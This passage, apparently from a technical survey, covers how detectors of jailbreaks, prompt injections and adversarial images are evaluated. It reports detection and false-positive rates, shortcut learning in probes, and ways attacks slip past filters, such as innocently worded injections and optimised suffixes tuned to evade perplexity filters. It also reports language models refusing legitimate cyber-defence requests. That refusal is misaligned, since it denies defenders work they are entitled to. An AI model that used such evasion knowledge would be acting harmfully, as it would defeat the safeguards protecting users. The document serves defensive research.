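In their BELLS-O benchmark, Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems that screen inputs or outputs. Some were built for the purpose, and others were general-purpose language models asked to judge a prompt. Some did extremely well on a test that excluded borderline requests. One version of Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. But the researchers ran the test five times on the same 300 requests, so the upper bound on the FPR is still about 1%.

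The jailbreak tests used requests disguised with encodings such as Base64, role-play scenarios, lists of unrelated questions and other methods. They also included harmless requests disguised in the same ways, and any flag on those counted as a false positive. The median false-positive rate (FPR) on these harmless requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% with an FPR of 12.5%, though it was slower and cost more.

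All the dedicated jailbreak detectors had an average FPR above 25%. Prompt Guard 2's average depends on one part of the test in which every harmless prompt is the same sentence disguised in a different way, so the average is weak evidence about harmless requests in general. Some of these flags would also count as correct under Meta's definition of a malicious prompt.

The specialised detectors did much better on two public collections of prompt injections. PIGuard, from the group that created NotInject, caught 92.1% of the injections with an FPR of 0.3%. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with an FPR of 14.4%. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harm instead of injections. Neither collection was made by disguising harmless requests as attacks, so PIGuard's 0.3% isn't evidence of how it would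 handle such requests.

### Refusals of real cyber-defence requests

Security staff have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the language models refused 12.2% of them. The models themselves refused the requests, rather than a separate detector flagging them, so operators had no threshold to adjust.

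The 12.2% includes flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to act on. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a blog post about the study, overstates the result by describing all of them as "outright refusal". The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

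The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. The words may not be the only cause, because they are more common in some tasks than others. The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and none for log analysis. They also refused more often when prompts said the user had permission, as in "I'm on the blue team". When Campbell and colleagues rewrote prompts to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to treat claims of permission as suspect because attackers often make them falsely.

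### What a detector learns instead of the attack

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless inputs in its training data, and that may be something other than the attack itself. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A test on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem if the same shortcut works there.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a clear case of this problem in linear probes that monitor AI agents. Developers usually train such a probe on recorded runs of an agent under attack, labeling the moments just after the agent read an injection as attacks and all other moments as harmless. In AgentDojo, the source of these runs, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the text longer.

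To test how well position in the conversation and text length alone predict an injection, the researchers trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only those features. Without access to the content of the texts or the model's computations, it reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same test, so their scores are little evidence that they detected injections.

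Kale and Vishwanath then made two kinds of harmless example for each attack. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. At the default threshold, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes, even in applications included in their training data. Their scores still partly separated attacks from clean twins, with a median AUROC of 0.87.

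To reduce these false alarms, the researchers added both kinds of example to the training data, labelled as harmless, and called them matched negatives. With the same classifier and no other changes, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across six open models, and those on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. Clean examples helped most when they came from the same moments as the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the runs cut them only to 45%.

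Matched negatives had mixed effects on detection. The table gives medians over the six models. An attack is successful if the agent obeyed it. For successful attacks, the threshold is set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The other rows use the default threshold.

| | Usual training data | With matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | |
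| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% |
| Injections without special formatting caught | 97% | 96% |
| Successful attacks caught | 91% | 95% |
| **New applications** | | |
| Clean twins flagged | 39% | 6% |
| Injections without special formatting caught | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks caught | 69% | 82% |

In familiar applications, adding matched negatives removed most false alarms with almost no loss in detection. In new applications, the probe's scores were lower for both attacks and harmless text, so the default threshold missed many more of the unformatted injections. At the stricter threshold, the probe with matched negatives caught more of the successful attacks than the usual probe did, but this advantage depended on the data used to set the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it on the new application's own traffic, the usual probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe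 with matched negatives caught 74%. Most clean twins score below a threshold that flags only 1% of that traffic, so it hides most of the shortcut's effect.

In familiar applications, the new probe still flagged a third of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. All the runs came from AgentDojo, which reuses attacker accounts within an application, so the probe may have detected some attacks by a familiar account number. In new applications, where those accounts didn't appear, it still ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.92.

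### Clean and attacked versions of web pages

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a larger scale. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most pairs use an injection that a deployed browser agent had encountered on a real website. The researchers trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. It had to classify each page and also score the attacked version above the clean one by a set margin, so it couldn't rely on differences in topic or layout.

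They compared it with general-purpose models prompted to look for injections, using the other 9,175 pairs. The detection rates below are derived from the reported accuracy and FPR, since the test has as many clean pages as attacked ones. The HTML and Markdown columns cover the same pages, but Markdown is a plainer text format.

| Detector | FPR, HTML | FPR, Markdown | Detection, HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
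| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 7.4% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 15.1% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 6.5% | 11% |

BrowseSafe-Guard did best overall, but its FPR was more than five times as high on Markdown versions of the same pages, even though its training had included that format. It also had the advantage of training on pages like those in the test. Most of the pages came from traffic that an earlier classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, and a language model then rewrote them to remove private information. FPRs on ordinary web pages could be quite different.

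Claude Fable 5.1's false-positive rate depended on how the researchers counted refusals. The model declined to judge between 25% and 30% of the pages. It flagged 6.5% of the clean HTML pages it did judge, or 23.6% if every refusal counts as a flag. An operator who blocks a page whenever the detector gives no verdict would see the higher rate.

The wording of the prompt also seems to affect the FPR. When Chen and colleagues built the benchmark, they had Claude Sonnet 5 check the clean pages and kept only those it classified as harmless. Later, with the prompt used for the detection test, the same model flagged 21% to 28% of the clean test pages, depending on the format. An operator who rewords such a detector's prompt needs to measure its FPR again.

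## Detection of attack types absent from training

A new type of attack can change a detector's detection rate but not its false-positive rate (FPR), because the FPR is calculated only from harmless inputs. This holds as long as the operator keeps the same detector and threshold, and harmless users keep sending the same kinds of input.

Suppose a detector flags none of 10,000 harmless inputs and 90 of 100 attacks. Attackers then take up a second technique and use it as often as the first, and the detector catches only 5% of the new attacks. (The numbers are invented.)

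| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs flagged | 0 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| Familiar attacks flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| New attacks flagged | None sent | 5 of 100 |
| FPR | 0% | 0% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 47.5% |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Flag rate | 0.89% | 0.93% |

The detection rate has almost halved, but the operator sees no sign of it. Every flag is still a real attack, and the flag rate has gone up slightly. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is still 0.03%, because it depends only on the 10,000 harmless inputs.

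Real detectors can also miss far more attacks of one type than of another at the same threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 on two kinds of injection hidden in documents. Both tests used the same threshold and the same 778 harmless documents, so the FPR was 14.5% in each. The detector missed 21.7% of the injections that planted scams or misinformation and 69.3% of those that changed the model's task.

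Testers can't bound the detection rate for future attacks the way a clean test bounds the FPR, because they can sample harmless inputs from current traffic but not techniques that attackers haven't invented yet. A detector that catches 90% of today's attacks may catch any share of future ones, from none to all.

The FPR can still rise around the time a new attack appears. When a jailbreak makes the news, for example, curious people may paste it into chatbots to ask how it works, and the operator may lower the threshold to catch it. The rise then comes from the change in harmless inputs or in the threshold, rather than from the attack itself.

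### How testers hold attacks back

The usual way to test a classifier is to train it on a random four-fifths of the data and test it on the rest. This makes the test too easy when many of the attacks are variants of one another. Suppose a collection contains five paraphrases of each attack. If one is in the test set, the chance that the other four are there too is only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the detector has almost always trained on another paraphrase of the same attack.

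A simple correction is to keep every paraphrase and disguised version of an example on the same side of the split, as Shire and Kim did. In *Gate AI* (2026), Goehausen and Sousa split 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks in two ways, once randomly by individual prompt and once with near-duplicates grouped. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the random split inflates the result. They also used one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, because a separate threshold for each would inflate the result further.

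Grouping removes copies, but the same techniques still appear on both sides. Testers have stricter designs for that:

- **Leave one attack family out.** The tester trains the detector without any attack made by one technique, tests it on that technique, and repeats this for each family.
- **Leave one dataset out.** The tester removes everything from one source, including its formatting and any harmless examples.
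- **Split by date.** The tester trains on data from before a certain day and tests on what arrived later.

How hard it is to detect a held-back attack family depends on how the families are defined. The test is easy if the held-back technique is a small variation on one in the training data. The detector can also recognise a dataset's formatting if other attacks from that dataset remain in training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, points out that the evaluation of TaskTracker, a detector that reads a model's activations, held back whole attack types but used the same datasets for training and testing.

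Training a detector on data from before a chosen date and testing it on later data comes closest to what an operator faces. Biswas cites Piet and colleagues for evidence that the miss rates of deployed filters rise over months as attacks change. But old techniques stay in use after the chosen date, so a good score may come mostly from detecting those. Harmless traffic also changes over the same period.

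Liu used dates to rule out memorisation. Llama 3.1 8B's training data ends in December 2023, six months before the AgentDojo benchmark was released, so it can't include AgentDojo's attack templates. When Liu gave the model the user's request and asked whether a tool's output tried to make the assistant do something else, the model detected 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections at a false-positive rate of 1%. Prompt injections are older than 2023, though, so the technique itself was probably familiar to the model.

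Testing on held-out data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. Kale and Vishwanath's classifier, which used only positions and text lengths, did almost as well on held-out applications because those also came from AgentDojo. When they compared attacks with clean copies of the same moments, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much a random split overstates performance. Using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of each of four open models. Fomin first tested the probes on random splits, then retrained them without one dataset and tested them on that dataset, repeating this for every dataset.

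| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop for Llama means that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. If the scores followed two equally wide bell curves, the detection rate at a 1% FPR would fall from about 92% to 34%.

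One likely reason is that six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe can classify these prompts correctly by identifying their source dataset, without detecting an attack. Fomin trained another classifier to predict the source dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

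For the datasets that contain only attacks, accuracy is the same as the detection rate. These are the results for the Llama probe at a threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset left out | Kind of attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the results of tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
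| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 42.8% |

The type of attack predicts the probe's detection rate poorly. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the detection rate on one was more than twice the rate on the other. Detection also depends on the model being probed, and the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

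New attacks explain only part of the fall in AUROC, because Fomin also left harmless datasets out of training. On these datasets, the Llama probe's FPR ranged from 0.4% for Dolly's clean instructions to 17.4% for emails from the energy company Enron. AUROC combines both kinds of error, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from attacks that score too low and how much from harmless texts that score too high.

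Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was left out, but 44.6% when the whole category was. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.8%, so training on other jailbreak datasets had hardly helped the probe with an unfamiliar one. For injections in outside text, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 61.6%, though on one injection dataset, LLMail, it rose by 9.9 points when the others were also left out.

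Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and removing the parts of the activations that best identify a dataset. None closed the gap, and the best gained 0.7 points. The study tested simple probes, so it doesn't establish that every detector would lose as much.

### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

The text around an attack can affect detection more than whether the attack was in the detector's training data. Liu examined this with PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input in the study and has public training data. That data includes 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA.

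BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found no attack from the test half in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard detected 95.1% of these unseen attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and adding the training half raised detection only to 97.9%. But the two halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document. On AgentDojo, PIGuard detected 2.1% of attacks.

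Liu then tested the reverse case, familiar attacks in a new setting. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in the product names of a simulated online shop. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that PIGuard benefited from having seen the other 53 in training.

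Detectors' rankings were more consistent between benchmarks for false-positive rates (FPRs) than for detection rates. Liu ranked 15 detectors on the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the detectors in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.67 for FPRs at the default thresholds, but only 0.28 for detection at an FPR of 1%. A detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while another, Sheltron, caught 20.1% and 95.2%. The benchmarks differ in both their attacks and their harmless outputs, but Liu notes that the false-positive results "do not depend on the attacker".

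The Horizon-Labs detector ranked first on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on other instructions planted in documents and tool results. For an operator, training on text similar to what the detector will screen is therefore a better sign of how well it will work than a high score on a benchmark of different text.

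### Frozen thresholds in *Confidently Wrong*

Biswas tested how three released detectors (ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2) perform when an operator sets a threshold once and never changes it. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a public collection of direct injections, then applied it unchanged to other data. The documents came from BIPIA, and the "hijacks" were instructions to the model, such as to translate its answer or replace words with emoji. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, with its FPR on the same test in brackets.

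| Test | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, used for the threshold | 54.8% (1.0%) | 53.2% (1.0%) | 83.7% (1.0%) |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% (1.3%) | 1.0% (16.6%) | 8.3% (19.6%) |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65.0% (39.7%) | 21.7% (14.5%) | 90.0% (2.7%) |
| Hijacks in documents | 69.3% (39.7%) | 69.3% (14.5%) | 96.7% (2.7%) |

The miss rates run from 1% to 97%, but unfamiliar attacks don't explain all of that range. All three detectors missed more than half of the attacks even in the collection used to set the threshold. They did much better on jailbreaks, which Biswas believes are close to what their developers trained them to catch.

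In this study, a "new" attack is one absent from the data used to set the threshold. It may have appeared in the detector's training data, but the vendors haven't published enough to check. Of the 15 detectors in Liu's study, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had training data open enough to audit.

The FPR changed between tests because the harmless inputs also changed, and it reached 46.0% for ProtectAI v2 on the harmless prompts of NotInject. So the frozen thresholds made detection in documents look better than it would be at the intended FPR. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.0% of the hijacks and ProtectAI v2 missed 99.3%. By comparison, flagging 1% of all inputs at random would miss 99% of the hijacks.

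Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5 7B, by asking it whether each input contained an injection and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. With its threshold frozen in the same way, the model missed 80.5% of the hijacks because the threshold was too strict for documents. Its FPR on the documents was only 0.1%, and its AUROC on the hijacks was 0.909, compared with 0.42 to 0.62 for the three detectors. Qwen would have caught more hijacks with a lower threshold. For the three detectors, no threshold would have given both a low FPR and useful detection.

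The missed attacks also had scores very close to zero. On each test, the average score of the attacks each detector missed was between about 0.001 and 0.007. If an operator sent every input that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see none of these attacks.

This result follows partly from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so every missed attack had a tiny score. An attack with a tiny score can still rank above most harmless prompts. On direct injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 53.2% of attacks but had an AUROC of 0.942, which implies that the missed attacks outscored about 90% of harmless prompts on average. The score is therefore somewhat useful for ranking inputs, but an operator shouldn't read it as the probability of an attack.

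Many of the missed injections worked. Biswas ran the document injections on two small Qwen models with no other protection, and 41% to 43% succeeded. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, missed attacks succeeded about as often (38–44%) as caught ones (37–46%), so the misses were not limited to attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Harmful wording or the structure of an injection

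Biswas then asked whether the detectors respond to harmful words or to the presence of an instruction where it doesn't belong. The experiment used instructions with harmful wording and others with innocent wording, and presented each both alone and inside an ordinary document. A detector that responds to wording should give the harmful instructions higher scores in either position. One that recognises the structure of an injection should give higher scores to instructions inside a document, whatever their wording. These are the average scores:

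| Detector | Innocent, alone | Harmful, alone | Innocent, in a document | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.226 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

None of the three detectors recognised injections by their structure. An innocently worded instruction inside a document is still an injection, but each detector gave it an average score of 0.07 or less.

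Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content. This fits the larger Prompt Guard 2, whose scores were much higher for harmful wording in both positions, but not ProtectAI v2, which scored innocent instructions more than twice as high as harmful ones when they stood alone. The surrounding document lowered ProtectAI v2's scores. In a follow-up test, the same innocent instructions averaged 0.007 within 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 within 600 characters of meaningless padding, so length wasn't the cause. Biswas calls this test exploratory because the idea for it came after the main results.

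If wording is unreliable, a detector could instead compare an instruction with the task the user set. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this. It uses the model's attention between the input and the instruction that defines the task. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each piece of text draws on every other piece. The classifier sorts inputs into those that contradict the task, those that support it and those that contain no instruction. For example, a grammar tool's advice to "use active voice for clarity" is an instruction, but it supports a writing assistant's task. The researchers report that the method also works in application areas absent from its training. However, GPT-4o wrote the examples in their benchmark, so different areas may still share a style.

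In Liu's tests, giving detectors the user's request didn't solve the problem. The two general-purpose models that received it caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks at an FPR of 1%, less than the best dedicated detectors. One of them caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question. Liu had asked it to look for unwanted actions and didn't try other prompts, so the prompt's wording may explain the low rate. Sheltron can also take the user's request as input, but its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% when it did. Its developers don't document this use and may not have trained Sheltron for it.

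### Transfer between attacks on images

Many attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Detectors trained on one gradient-based attack often catch others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, adapted CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, to detect altered photographs of faces. They trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on eight, four of which are shown in the table. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for altered and clean images.

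| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 84.4% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| TIFGSM | 94.6% | 94.2% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| TIPIM | 95.8% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

Among FGSM, PGD and four closely related attacks, the score was above 98% for every combination of training and test attack. Detectors trained on any of these six did worse on TIFGSM and usually worse still on TIPIM, which alters faces to hide a person's identity. Detectors trained on either TIFGSM or TIPIM did better on the other than on the group of six.

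If the tests in a given row all used the same clean images and threshold, the whole drop along that row is due to missed attacks. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the FPR, and macro-F1 is a poor measure of detection when the FPR has to be close to zero.

The weak transfer to TIPIM also depended on how strongly the attacks altered the images. When the researchers repeated the test at another attack strength, the detector trained on FGSM scored 98.8% on TIPIM, up from 84.4%, while its score on TIFGSM stayed near 94%. They attribute the original drop to TIPIM being a physical attack, but elsewhere they classify it as gradient-based.

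In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a detector on artificial variations of one attack, FGSM, to try to prepare it for many attacks. They measured the noise that FGSM adds to images, changed its statistical pattern at random for each batch of training images, and added the result to selected areas of half the images. They compared the detector with earlier ones on eight attacks, some gradient-based and some designed to get around defences.

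| Detector | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Time for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID (2018) | 0.894 | 0.978 | 1.8 seconds |
| LiBRe | 0.857 | 0.955 | 2.6 seconds |
| SPAD | 0.981 | 0.989 | 4.6 seconds |
| EPSAD | 0.992 | 0.9998 | 397 seconds |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.986 | 0.994 | 4.9 seconds |

The newer detectors performed much more consistently across attacks than LID and LiBRe did. EPSAD had the highest AUROC on six of the eight attacks but took about 80 times as long as Perturbation Forgery. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still miss many attacks at a low FPR.

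The same researchers say that attacks made with generative models are harder for older detectors to detect. These attacks change the most noticeable parts of a picture strongly and the background weakly, whereas a typical gradient-based attack spreads its changes more evenly. The researchers therefore added noise only to selected areas, and they report that their detector also generalises to generative and physical attacks.

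### Scoring by the worst attack

A detector can have a good average detection rate across several attacks while missing one of them nearly every time. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 261 of 869 attacks, or 30%. It missed only 1% of the 396 jailbreaks but 69% of the hijacks. With more hijacks and fewer jailbreaks in the test, its average would have been much worse. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues report detection separately for each attack family.

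*MEAD* (Granese et al., 2022) proposed a stricter score for detectors of adversarial images. The tester uses each of several attacks to make an adversarial version of each image, then keeps the versions that fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for an image only if it flags all of these versions. This represents an attacker who can choose the most effective attack for each image.

If three attacks each fool the classifier on the same 100 images, and a detector catches 95% of the first, 90% of the second and 80% of the third, its average detection rate is about 88%. Its worst-case score, the share of images on which it catches all three attacks, depends on how much the misses overlap. If they all fall on the same 20 images, the score is 80%. If each miss falls on a different image, the detector fails on 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 images and the score is 65%, which is lower than its detection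 rate for even the most difficult attack.

Adding another attack to the test can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, and the FPR stays the same because the clean images don't change. The score understates how well the detector works against an attacker who knows only one technique. It may overstate how well the detector works against an attacker who invents a new technique, since the test includes only attacks the tester already had, or against one who studies the detector. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences, including detectors, with attacks adapted to each.

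## Detectors built without examples of attacks

A detector that never trains on attacks can't learn to recognize only particular attack techniques. Some of these detectors, called anomaly detectors, learn what harmless inputs look like and flag anything unusual. Others ignore how an input looks and flag only an event that harmless use should never cause, such as a secret random string appearing in a chatbot's reply. Operators still need real attacks to measure how many either kind of detector catches.

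### Flagging unusual inputs

Building an anomaly detector takes three steps:

1. Fit a model to harmless inputs.
2. Use the model to score how unusual each new input is.
3. Score a separate set of harmless inputs and set the threshold at a quantile of their scores. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of them don't exceed.

The third step works for any detector that produces a score. In the PVDetector study, Wang and colleagues applied it to every competing detector that needed a threshold.

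By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule flags the inputs that are most common among attacks relative to harmless traffic. An anomaly detector has data only on harmless traffic, so it flags whatever is rarest there. In the earlier example with four kinds of email, the two rules flag the same emails, because the rarest kinds also had the highest ratios. They differ if, say, 0.05% of harmless emails are in Welsh and no attacks are. With an FPR limit of 0.1%, the detector first flags emails that tell the reader to ignore earlier instructions (0.01% of harmless email) and then all those in Welsh. Adding emails with hidden text (0.09%) would exceed the limit, so the detector catches 40% of attacks instead of 70%.

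### Perplexity filters

The most common anomaly detector for text is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it).

A perplexity filter flags a text whose perplexity is above a threshold. If the language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity is 20. The filter is meant to catch jailbreaks written by an optimisation program, which often end in a string of gibberish.

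A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short string of gibberish in a long one. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1 in 50,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 41, only twice the ordinary level of 20, and with 2,000 ordinary tokens it would be about 22. A windowed filter avoids this problem by checking a few tokens at a time. A window containing only gibberish would have a perplexity of 50,000, however long the prompt was.

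Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on harmful requests with an optimised suffix of 20 tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filters caught between 99% and 100% of the prompts with suffixes. The researchers then ran them on ordinary instructions from a collection called AlpacaEval:

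| Model that calculates perplexity | FPR, whole prompt | FPR, windows of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The threshold guaranteed that no AdvBench prompt would trigger the filter, but ordinary instructions were more varied than AdvBench's prompts. The guarantee also meant that the filter would pass every harmful request in AdvBench, because plainly worded requests for something dangerous are normal English.

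Harmless text can have a high perplexity for many reasons. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms, and warns that one threshold may not suit every topic. Everyday chat can also cause false alarms. The improbable-text filter produced too many on real users' prompts when its threshold was set on clean instructions. A few suspicious prompts don't seem to explain such mismatches, since the results hardly changed when Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with explicit jailbreak markers from another collection of real conversations.

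Perplexity filters can miss attacks written in readable language. In the Gemini tests, perplexity filtering worked extremely well against Beam Search, an attack that produces gibberish, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined BEAST, another optimisation attack, on 21 prompts. The attack raised the highest perplexity within the prompt in only 2 of them and the average perplexity in 9. The prompts also differed so much that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses.

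An attacker who knows about the filter can also have the optimiser favour probable text. When Jain and colleagues tried this, the attacks almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. Pushing the optimiser further towards probable text made the attacks useless. The researchers cautioned that this result applied to the optimisers available in 2023.

### U-CAN, an image detector trained on unaltered images

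Anomaly detectors for images usually examine a classifier's internal activations, because the changes to the pixels are too small to stand out. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, built one called U-CAN, which works as follows with a classifier called ResNet-50:

1. Train the classifier on unaltered images and freeze it.
2. Attach a small network to each of 16 places inside the classifier. Each small network turns the activations there into a list of 512 numbers, scaled so that only its direction matters.
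3. Train the small networks on unaltered images so that pictures of the same class point in nearly the same direction and different classes point in different ones.
4. Keep the small networks from a certain depth onwards, chosen by how well they separate the classes on validation images.
5. Run a calibration set of unaltered images through the system and store their directions.
6. For each new image, find the stored directions closest to its own at each depth. Flag the image if it fits in with its neighbours much less well than the calibration images do.

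The third step uses a method from face recognition called ArcFace. Ordinary training rewards a high value of cos θ, where θ is the angle between an image's direction and that of its class. ArcFace uses cos(θ + *m*) instead, which treats every image as if it were farther from its own class by a fixed margin *m*. To compensate, the network has to pack each class more tightly. An altered image should then stand out more clearly from unaltered ones.

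The last two steps make up an existing detector, deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN). Mizrahi and colleagues also combined U-CAN with another detector, deep neural rejection (DNR), which checks for inconsistencies between layers. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three classifiers and three image datasets, for attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
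|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 77.8% | 87.7% | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| U-CAN with DKNN | 83.0% | 93.3% | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| DNR | 69.3% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| U-CAN with DNR | 84.6% | 95.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |

U-CAN improved both detectors against every attack, but the researchers did not report its FPR, and F1 leaves it wide open. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, a detection rate of *d* and an FPR of *f* give

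F1 = 2*d* / (1 + *d* + *f*).

An F1 of 85.8% could therefore mean a detection rate of 75% with no false alarms, or a detection rate of 100% with an FPR of 33%. A detector that flags every image has an F1 of 66.7%, and DNR alone did hardly better on one of the three classifiers, scoring between 66.4% and 69.0%.

U-CAN was trained without attack data, but Mizrahi and colleagues used examples of each attack to set its threshold. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 score separately for each combination of detector, attack, classifier and image set. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming would have to set the threshold at a quantile of harmless scores, and the F1 scores don't show how many attacks U-CAN would catch at that threshold.

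### When harmless examples are enough

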